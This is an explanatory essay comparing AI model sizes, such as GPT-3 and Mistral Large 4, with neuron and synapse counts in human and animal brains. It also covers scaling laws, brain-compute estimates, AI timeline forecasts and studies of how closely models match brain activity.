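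So the lower end of the range looks more likely, with nearly all the synapses in the cortex. Dividing 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 16.3 billion cortical neurons gives about 9,200 per neuron. But one study of 158 cortical neurons found an average of nearly 30,000, which would mean almost 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the cortex. The totals also change over a lifetime, because synapses form and disappear as people learn. For comparisons with AI, 10¹⁴ is a convenient round number, but it could be several times too low.

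### Counting the parts of GPT-3

The parameters of an AI model are easy to count if its developer publishes the design. OpenAI did so in 2020 for GPT-3, whose largest version, Davinci, has 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers. The length of this list is called the model's width. The list passes through 96 layers, each with two parts.

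The first part, attention, lets the model use information from earlier tokens. It has four square tables of weights, each 12,288 by 12,288. The second, the feed-forward part, has 49,152 units that each read all 12,288 numbers, followed by another table that turns the units' outputs back into a list of 12,288. Since 49,152 is four times the width, its two tables are each as large as four of the square ones. A layer therefore has as many weights as 12 square tables:

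12 × 12,288² ≈ 1.81 billion parameters per layer

96 × 1.81 billion ≈ 174 billion parameters

The embedding table, which holds a starting list of numbers for each of about 50,000 possible tokens, adds another 0.6 billion parameters. The biases and a few other small parts hardly affect the total.

The feed-forward units number 96 × 49,152, or about 4.7 million. Counting every other number that a weight table produces would raise this to about 10.6 million, so the definition matters by only a factor of about two. With the round figures of 86 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, the comparisons with a human brain are:

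- GPT-3 has about twice as many parameters as the brain has neurons.
- It has about 570 times fewer parameters than the brain has synapses.
- It has about 18,000 times fewer units than the brain has neurons.

Only the first comparison, the one in the picture that circulates online, makes GPT-3 larger than a brain. A better count of neurons wouldn't correct this, since GPT-3 would still appear 1.8 times as large if the brain had 99 billion neurons instead of 86 billion.

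GPT-3 has about 37,000 parameters for each feed-forward unit, whereas a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses has about 1,200 synapses for each neuron. Because these ratios differ, no single conversion rate could match both units to neurons and parameters to synapses.

### Current models

Mistral Large 4, a 2026 model from the French company Mistral AI, shows how the comparison has changed. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* describes it as an open-weight "mixture of experts". Anyone can download its parameters, and it uses only a few of its many separate blocks of units for each token. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) reports that when the company previewed the model in early October, its documentation gave 1.05 trillion parameters in total and 49 billion active ones, meaning those used for each token. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model card released with the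 weights later that month gives about 52 billion active parameters.

| | GPT-3 | Mistral Large 4, all parameters | Mistral Large 4, active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 1.05 trillion | 49–52 billion |
| Parameters for each of 86 billion neurons | 2.0 | 12 | About 0.6 |
| Synapses for each parameter, if the brain has 10¹⁴ | 570 | 95 | About 2,000 |
| Synapses for each parameter, if the brain has 10¹⁵ | 5,700 | 950 | About 20,000 |

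Mistral Large 4 has six times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses fewer than a third as many for any one token. Its total number of parameters is 12 times the number of neurons in a brain, but the number it uses for each token is only about half the number of neurons.

Published counts also depend on what the developer includes. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) lists the previous model, Mistral Large 3, at 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. The model card, *Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512*, splits this into a language model with 673 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, and a separate 2.5-billion-parameter part for processing images. A similar choice might explain the two figures for the active parameters of Mistral Large 4. Differences this small don't matter when the number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of ten.

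OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameter counts of their leading models. People often quote 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. Comparing one of these models with a brain therefore means guessing the model's size as well as estimating the brain's. *Physical Foundation Models* puts the largest current networks at around one trillion parameters. If that is right, the largest networks are about the size of Mistral Large 4.

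### One weight used many times

Comparing parameters with synapses avoids the mistake of comparing connections with cells, but a model can use the same weight in many places, while a synapse connects two particular cells in one place. For example, a network can detect edges in an image by sliding a filter of 3 by 3 weights across it and doing the same calculation at every point. For an image of 200 by 200 pixels, that makes 40,000 positions and 360,000 multiplications, all with the same nine weights. A brain can't slide a synapse across the visual field, so a network of neurons that did the same job in one step would need separate connections for each position, or 360,000 synapses in total to match the filter's nine parameters.

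Language models reuse weights in a similar way, applying the same tables to every token. GPT-3 can handle 2,048 tokens at once. If each use of a weight counted as a separate connection, a full window of text would give

175 billion × 2,048 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁴ connections

which is more than three times the usual round figure for the brain's synapses. The feed-forward units, counted separately for each token, would number nearly 10 billion instead of 4.7 million.

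This way of counting is also unfair to the brain, which reuses its synapses over time. A window of 2,048 tokens is about 1,500 English words, which take a person about six minutes to read. In that time, a synapse that received one spike a second would act 360 times. A model also reuses its weights across the text. Parameter and synapse counts leave out this reuse, so they don't measure how much work either system does.

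### Active parameters

A parameter count understates the number of connections in a model that reuses its parameters. In a mixture of experts, it overstates how much the model computes for one token, because only some of the experts run. According to news.at, Mistral Large 4 has 128 experts and uses four of them at each step, along with one shared expert that always runs. If the 128 are equal in size, the 124 idle ones must hold the 998 billion inactive parameters, or about 8 billion each. The four chosen experts would then hold about 32 billion of the 52 billion active parameters. The other 20 billion or so belong to the shared expert, attention and other parts that run for every token.

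Whether to compare a model's total or active parameter count with the brain depends on the question. The total is relevant to how much the model can store, since different tokens in a long text go to different experts and most of the parameters may eventually be used. The active count determines most of the arithmetic for each token.

In a brain, too, only some synapses are active at once. If a neuron fires once a second and the effect of each spike at a synapse lasts 5 milliseconds, that synapse is active 0.5% of the time. With 10¹⁴ synapses, about 5 × 10¹¹ would be active at any moment. Comparing all of a brain's synapses with only a model's active parameters therefore exaggerates the gap. But a silent synapse belongs to a cell that can respond at any moment, whereas an unselected expert has no effect on the current token.

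### Precision and storage

A computer can store a parameter with more or fewer digits. Mistral offers Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, in versions that use 16, 8 and 4 bits per parameter and take up about 1.35, 0.68 and 0.34 terabytes. The 16-bit version stores four times as much information as the 4-bit version, with the same number of parameters. Developers use the shorter formats because models usually lose little ability if their weights are rounded carefully.

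One way to allow for this is to compare storage in bits. The study of paired synapses in the rat's hippocampus found 26 distinguishable sizes, which makes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits per synapse. If human synapses are similar, 10¹⁴ of them could hold

10¹⁴ × 4.7 / 8 ≈ 5.9 × 10¹³ bytes

or 59 terabytes. Mistral Large 4 takes 2.1 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The brain's advantage is then a factor of 28 instead of the 95 in the earlier table, because each parameter takes more than three times as many bits as a synapse. If the model rounds its parameters to 4 bits, the advantage grows to 112. These are capacities, and neither a brain nor a model necessarily fills its capacity with anything useful.

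The 59 terabytes cover only the strengths of the synapses. A description of the brain also has to record which neurons each synapse connects. Nowinski calculates that giving each of 86 billion neurons its own number requires 37 binary digits, which he rounds up to 5 bytes. He allots 14 bytes to each synapse, with 5 for each of the two neurons' numbers and 2 more on each side to identify the exact contact point.

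| What is stored | Assumption | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths of the brain's synapses | 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits | 59 TB |
| Strengths, with the higher synapse count | 10¹⁵ synapses at 4.7 bits | 590 TB |
| The brain's wiring, without strengths | 10¹⁴ synapses at 14 bytes | 1,400 TB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion parameters at 16 bits | 2.1 TB |
| Mistral Large 4, rounded | 1.05 trillion parameters at 4 bits | 0.5 TB |

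By this estimate, the wiring takes about 24 times as much storage as the strengths. A language model needs almost no storage for its wiring, because every unit in a layer receives every input and a weight's place in the table shows what it connects. A few numbers, such as 96 layers and a width of 12,288, are enough to describe how GPT-3's parts fit together. In a brain, learning can change which neurons connect, and the parameter comparison leaves that out.

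The 1,400 terabytes overstate how much information the wiring holds, though. Nowinski was estimating the storage for a complete map, and neurons don't connect at random across the entire brain. Many connections are local or follow rules about which types of cell join, so a compressed description could be much shorter, but nobody knows by how much.

### Change and timing

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so information from a conversation has to be stored elsewhere. For each token, GPT-3 keeps two temporary lists of 12,288 numbers in every layer, which allow attention to use information from earlier text. That makes about 2.4 million numbers per token, or 4.8 billion for a full context window. These numbers are not parameters, and they disappear when the conversation ends.

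A brain's permanent and temporary storage overlap, because synapses hold old memories, change to form new ones, and also vary in strength from moment to moment. A synapse that has just fired repeatedly may run low on neurotransmitter and have a weaker effect until it recovers. So a synapse count covers structures involved in both long-term and short-term memory, while a parameter count leaves out the model's short-term memory.

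Timing also makes it unclear how many parameters are needed to represent one synapse. A weight in a language model is a single number that the model multiplies by in the same way every time. A reasonable description of a synapse might need its strength, how quickly it weakens with repeated use, and how quickly it recovers. With three numbers for each synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses would need 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. But if all synapses of the same type weaken and recover at the same rates, billions of them could share the last two numbers, and the total would stay close to 10¹⁴.

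### Why people still make the comparison

Defenders of the comparison accept most of these differences but reply that an estimate within a factor of ten or a hundred can still be useful. Some of the differences are small on that scale. For example, if a neuron with 1,000 synapses also has five other adjustable properties, such as its firing threshold, these add only 0.5% to its number of parameters.

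They can also compare the model with only the parts of the brain that do what it does. Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the regions best known for handling language, take up perhaps 3 of the roughly 50 areas on a standard map of the cortex. That is 6% of the cortex's 16 billion neurons, or about a billion. At 1,000 synapses each, they would have about a trillion synapses, roughly as many as Mistral Large 4 has parameters. On this reasoning, it is unsurprising that models of this size write fluently.

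The match is less impressive than it looks, because it assumes 1,000 synapses per neuron. Using the cortical estimate's figure of 9,200 would give the two regions about 9 trillion synapses. Talking sensibly also takes knowledge of the world, which isn't confined to those regions. The same method gives a very different ratio for hearing. The auditory cortex takes up about 7% of the cortex, which would give it about 1.1 trillion synapses. OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper has between one and two billion parameters and transcribes speech about as well as people do in many conditions. That is several hundred synapses per parameter, compared with about one for language. The gap may exist because the auditory cortex does much more than transcribe speech, but then the comparison requires measuring how much of a brain region each task uses.

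*Physical Foundation Models* uses its biology counting argument more modestly, to ask what kind of hardware future AI might need. The paper argues that people would probably build models with 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁸ parameters if they could afford to. At 8 bits each, 10¹⁸ parameters would fill an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Reading them once at a trillion bits a second would take about 90 days, which is why the paper proposes building the parameters into the hardware. Reading 10¹⁵ parameters at the same rate would take a little over two hours. An engineer would plan differently for these two cases, so even a rough estimate would be useful if it gave good grounds for choosing between them. But the choice depends on how much to allow for the complexity of real neurons, which is mostly guesswork.

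In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, took models' shortage of parameters as a sign that they use their parameters better than brains use connections. The counting argument instead takes it as a sign that models may need to grow. Hinton reasoned that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model has at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 knows hundreds of times more than any one person, so perhaps models have a better learning algorithm than brains do.

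Correcting the synapse count by a factor of three wouldn't undermine Hinton's argument. If models stored knowledge only as efficiently as brains, one with a hundredth of the connections still shouldn't know hundreds of times more. But the argument also depends on the assumption that most of the brain's synapses are for knowing facts. Many of them are used for movement, vision and other abilities that GPT-4 lacks or has only in part.

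Models also learn from far more text than people do. A person who read 250 words a minute without stopping for 80 years would get through about 10.5 billion words. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words, more than 20 times as much. A model might answer more questions correctly than a person because it was trained on more text, even if its learning algorithm is worse. A fairer comparison would be to train a model on only as much language as a person hears and reads, and then test what each had learned.

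## Whether size predicts ability in animals and models

Comparing a model's parameters with a brain's neurons or synapses is useful only if the counts help predict something, such as which of two systems will do better on a test. This should be easiest for systems of the same kind, such as two monkeys, or two models that a company trained in the same way. It is harder for an elephant and a crow, whose ancestors separated more than 300 million years ago. If a count fails for elephants and crows, it is unlikely to work for a brain and a chatbot, which have even less in common.

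### Neurons in elephants, bears and birds

Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, dissolved the brain of one adult male African elephant and counted its cells using the method that gave 86 billion neurons for humans. The elephant had 257 billion, three times as many, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. Other mammals have on average about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cerebral cortex, while the elephant had 45. The extra neurons in the cerebellum may help control the trunk, which contains about 90,000 separate bundles of muscle (*Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants*).

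The elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as a person's but has only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16.3 billion. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues take this as support for the idea that people owe their superior abilities to the number of neurons in the cortex. That is plausible, because the cortex is heavily involved in planning, reasoning and language. However, Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that the best predictor of ability was the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined. The elephant has 256 billion neurons in those two regions, while a person has only 85 billion. Dropping the cerebellum after seeing the elephant result is justified only if the number of neurons in the cortex then predicts ability in other animals.

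The narrower rule makes some surprising predictions. Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, found about 251 million neurons in a brown bear's cortex and 250 million in a cat's, although the bear's cortex was nine times heavier. Raccoons had 438 million in a cortex the size of the cat's. If the number of cortical neurons determines ability, a bear should be about as clever as a cat, and a raccoon cleverer than either. The group didn't test behaviour, and it examined only one or two animals of each species.

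Birds provide some of the best evidence for Herculano-Houzel's view. Crows and parrots have small brains, yet they use tools and solve problems that people once thought only primates could solve. *Bird brains* reports that Olkowicz and colleagues found about twice as many neurons in the brains of parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows, as in primate brains of similar mass. These birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium, the region that includes the cortex in mammals. Parrots have about 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, compared with 0.26 in mammals, according to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*. As a result, some crows and parrots have as many pallial neurons as some primates (*Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*). Bird species with more pallial neurons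 also tend to be more innovative, according to a survey summarised in *Recent developments in parrot cognition*.

### Objections to the cortical count

Ravens fit the rule when compared with monkeys, but not when compared with apes. A raven has about 1.2 billion pallial neurons, while gorillas and orangutans have an estimated 8 to 9 billion neurons in the cortex. Yet *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that young ravens did about as well as great apes on most of the tests. Either the tests were too easy to show a difference between the species, or a sevenfold difference in neurons matters less than how the neurons connect.

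Whales can't provide a clean test of Herculano-Houzel's theory until researchers agree on how many neurons they have. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* reports that the long-finned pilot whale has twice as many neurons in its neocortex, the main part of the cortex, as a human. By the theory, it should be cleverer than people. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* reports that the minke whale had roughly 3 billion cortical neurons, about a third as many as a gorilla or orangutan, which would place it between monkeys and great apes. These are different species, but the two research groups also disagree about neuron counts in large-brained whales and dolphins generally, and the counts depend partly on the method.

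Another objection is that neuron counts partly reflect body size. In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated neuron counts for dinosaurs from the shape of their skulls and proposed that *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared key cognitive features with monkeys and apes. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, reply that neuron numbers evolve together with body mass in birds and mammals, so a huge animal could have many neurons without being especially clever. They add that some small-brained fish show abilities comparable to those of large-brained animals, including primates.

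The minke whale study still calls the number of pallial neurons the strongest anatomical correlate of cognitive ability across vertebrates, and the critics haven't shown that another simple measure does better. But the study says its ranking holds only if the animals have similar connectivity. *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), a blog post that broadly accepts Herculano-Houzel's case, also says that the organisation of neurons into circuits matters, not only their number. The count seems to be a rough guide to large differences between animals if we already know which part of the brain to count, but nobody knows which part of a language model would correspond to the pallium.

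Some people also use neuron counts to decide how much an animal's welfare should matter compared with a person's. They argue that neurons carry out whatever processes produce experience, so an animal with more of them may be able to feel more, and that researchers can count neurons but can't measure feelings. A chicken has about 220 million neurons, so it would count for about 1/390 of a person. Adam Shriver of the research organisation Rethink Priorities argued against this in *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* (2022). He found no good evidence that pain is more intense in brains with more neurons, though he allowed that the count might be one of several considerations. The result also depends on which neurons are counted. An elephant would matter three times as much as a person if all neurons count, but only a third as much if only cortical ones do.

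### Scaling laws

Researchers can vary an AI model's size and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do with animals. They usually measure the model's loss, which is lower when the model is better at predicting the next token of a text. A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to model size and the amount of training. *Physical Foundation Models* cites such laws as one reason developers keep building larger models.

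Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold cuts the second term to a bit less than half its size but leaves the third unchanged.

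In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any increase in computing on larger models. With ten times the computing, a model should be 5.5 times as large and train on 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann's group concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, and tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same computing as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its training data.

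| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Operations in training (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Loss predicted by the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects | 60% | About 67.5% |

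Chinchilla lost a little from being smaller but gained much more from the extra data. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that Hoffmann's group had fitted the constants in the formula badly. With the corrected constants, the formula still gives Chinchilla the advantage.

Parameter count predicts loss only when the amount of data and the training method stay the same. Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but performed worse. The argument from the number of synapses in the brain leaves out data.

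### Ability per parameter since Chinchilla

Chinchilla had 20 training tokens per parameter. Developers have since trained small models on far more tokens per parameter, because small models cost less to run. In 2024 Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. That same year, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored about 69% on MMLU, slightly better than Chinchilla, which has 18 times as many parameters.

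Chaojun Xiao and colleagues tried to measure this trend in *Densing law of LLMs* (2025). For each open model, they estimated how many parameters a reference series of models would need to perform as well, then divided that number by the model's actual parameter count. The highest ratio doubled about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a model can match one from a year earlier with about an eleventh of the parameters. The estimate depends on public tests, whose questions can leak into training data, so the real improvement may be slower. Even at a much slower rate, no fixed number of parameters would correspond to a given level of ability.

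The same is true of models released within months of each other. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compared OpenAI's two new open models with leading Chinese ones on the then-current version of its Intelligence Index, which combined several tests into one score.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B (July 2025 version) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 64 |
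| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 59 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 48 |

The largest model came second, one point ahead of OpenAI's larger model, which has about a sixth of its total parameters and a seventh of its active ones. But OpenAI's larger model beat its smaller one by ten points, so size helped between two models from the same developer. All four models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can set OpenAI's models to reason for longer, which usually improves the answers without adding parameters.

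*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also found that a smaller model outperformed a larger one. It tested three models on 2,362 multiple-choice questions about clips from the sitcom *Friends*. Qwen3-Omni, with 30 billion parameters, answered 82% correctly, compared with 74% for Ming-flash-omni-2.0, which has about 100 billion, and 66% for MiniCPM-o 4.5, which has 9 billion. Another Qwen model had written the questions, which may have favoured Qwen3-Omni.

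### Counting operations instead of parts

Some researchers estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to do what a brain does, rather than comparing parts. This avoids two problems with parameter counts, which ignore the reuse of weights and include experts that don't run. Joseph Carlsmith made the most thorough attempt, using four methods, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy.

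His main method starts from what neurons do:

1. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. If neurons fire on average between 0.1 and 1 times a second, then 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second.
3. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to model the effect of each arriving spike, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thought the same range would probably also cover learning and determining when each cell fires. His second method takes a part of the nervous system that computers can already partly imitate, such as the retina, and scales up the computation required to the whole brain. The third uses the physical limit that erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more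 operations per second than that. The fourth method is based on how much information the brain's parts can send one another, but he didn't get a firm number from it.

He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ is unlikely to be necessary. The range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is wide because of steps 1 to 3, and especially because nobody knows how much of a neuron's behaviour matters. The artificial networks that imitate one cortical cell show how much this changes the result. The version with 9.2 million parameters needs about two operations per parameter every millisecond, which comes to 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 86 billion cells. The version with 8,104 parameters would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁸. Both totals are too high, because the cerebellum's many tiny cells should take far less computation to imitate.

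Operations per second are also an awkward measure of a language model, because the rate depends on how fast someone runs it. Mistral Large 4 uses about 10¹¹ operations for each token. At 10 tokens a second, faster than most people talk, that is 10¹² FLOP/s, a thousandth of Carlsmith's central figure. At 10,000 tokens a second, shared among many users, the same model would match that figure without being more capable. Carlsmith's estimate can help to show whether a computer is fast enough to do what a brain does, but not whether anyone knows how to program it.

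### Cotra's forecast and Yudkowsky's objection

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She wanted to know when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed that such a system would need about ten times as many operations a second as a brain, because human designers would probably be less efficient than evolution. Next she estimated how much computing it would take to train the system, using several comparisons with biology that she called anchors. The smallest was the computing a brain does as a person grows up:

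10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) = 10²⁴ operations

The largest anchor was the computing done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations. The anchors in between used scaling laws to estimate how much training a network as large as the brain would need. Cotra gave each anchor a weight, then projected when someone could afford that much computing as chips became cheaper, training methods improved and companies spent more. Her median date was about 2050.

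Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), arguing that brains and AI systems use computing in such different ways that the amount one needs is almost no help in estimating the amount the other needs. He pointed out that nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers learned to supply a computer with as much energy as a brain uses. He also recalled that in 1988 Hans Moravec had used an estimate of the brain's computing to forecast human-level AI for around 2010. Computers reached the estimated level roughly on time, but human-level AI did not appear.

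Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors are more useful for setting rough limits than for picking a year. If developers could repeat all the computing in evolution, it would be surprising if they still couldn't build such a system, even by crude methods. This is a reasonable defence of the largest anchor, but not of the median, which depends on the middle anchors and on Cotra's weights.

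The year 2050 is still far off, but the evidence so far suggests that Cotra underestimated the pace of some advances. She assumed that better methods would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed by language models had halved about every eight months. In 2022 Cotra moved her median estimate earlier, to about 2040, partly because she decided that AI able to automate research would be enough.

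The smallest anchor, an estimate of the computing a person's brain does while growing up, has already failed as a threshold. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 38 times that estimate, to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and the model could not do everything an adult can. Cotra had given this anchor little weight. Its failure supports Yudkowsky's point that the same amount of computing can produce very different results in a brain and a model. But the broader idea that more computing makes more capable AI possible has held up well, and it doesn't depend on biology.

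### Whether larger models resemble brains more

Size might still matter in another way if larger models process language more like brains do. To test this, researchers record the brain activity of people listening to a story and give the same story to a model. They then fit a formula that predicts the brain activity from the numbers the model computes as it processes the story, and test the formula on recordings they didn't use to fit it. The better the predictions, the more "brain-like" or "aligned" they call the model.

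*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes an early study in which each tenfold increase in a model's parameters improved its predictions of brain activity by about the same amount. But larger models also represent each word with a longer list of numbers, which makes it easier to fit almost any data. To correct for this, another study cited in the review compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and list length. The advantage of larger models then shrank or even reversed.

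More recent studies disagree about how far the benefit of size extends. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) reports that larger models aligned more closely with brain recordings of people thinking of new uses for objects. The correlation between size and alignment was 0.90 among five Gemma-3 models, which ranged from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It was 0.89 among six Qwen2.5 models, though this depended heavily on the two largest.

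*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models predict brain activity better only up to a point. The study used recordings of nine people listening to stories and models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 3-billion-parameter model predicted brain activity as well as the 14-billion one, and both did clearly better than the 1.5-billion one. Storing the weights with fewer digits usually made little difference to the predictions, even when it made the model worse at grammar. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), which studied 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French, also found no consistent gain between about 7 and 14 billion parameters.

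Larger language models can be worse at predicting how people's brains respond to words. These predictions use a model's surprisal for a word, which is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Surprisal is useful here because unexpected words produce a different brain response from expected ones. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports that larger models' surprisal matched brain responses less well in two sets of scans, although in one further analysis the trend was significant in only one set. A likely reason is that large models are trained on so much text that they predict rare words better than people do.

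Zhang and colleagues compared seven models that can take in video, sound and text together, using brain scans of four people who had watched six seasons of *Friends*. They fitted formulas that predict brain activity from each model's lists of numbers on the first five seasons and tested them on the sixth, averaging the correlation between predicted and real activity over 1,000 small regions of the cortex. They also shortened every model's lists to the same length, which removes the simplest advantage of larger models.

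| Model | Total parameters | Brain-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Ming-flash-omni-2.0 | 100 billion | 0.381 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 9 billion | 0.361 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 31 billion | 0.355 |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 30.5 billion | 0.347 |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 30.5 billion | 0.347 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 10.7 billion | 0.340 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 5.5 billion | 0.337 |

The largest model has the highest score and the smallest has the lowest, but the second smallest has the second highest. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of parameter count accounts for about half of the variation in these scores, but only about a tenth without Ming. Seven models from five families are too few to separate the effect of size from differences in design and training data. The more brain-like models also did not do reliably better on three public tests of ability.

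The differences between the models are also small compared with the effects of how they were tested. When the group extracted the numbers from Qwen3-Omni in a slightly different way, its score rose from 0.347 to 0.365, which would have put it in second place. Giving Ming the video and sound as well as the subtitles raised its score from 0.250 to 0.381, an increase of about three times the gap between the most and least brain-like models in the table.
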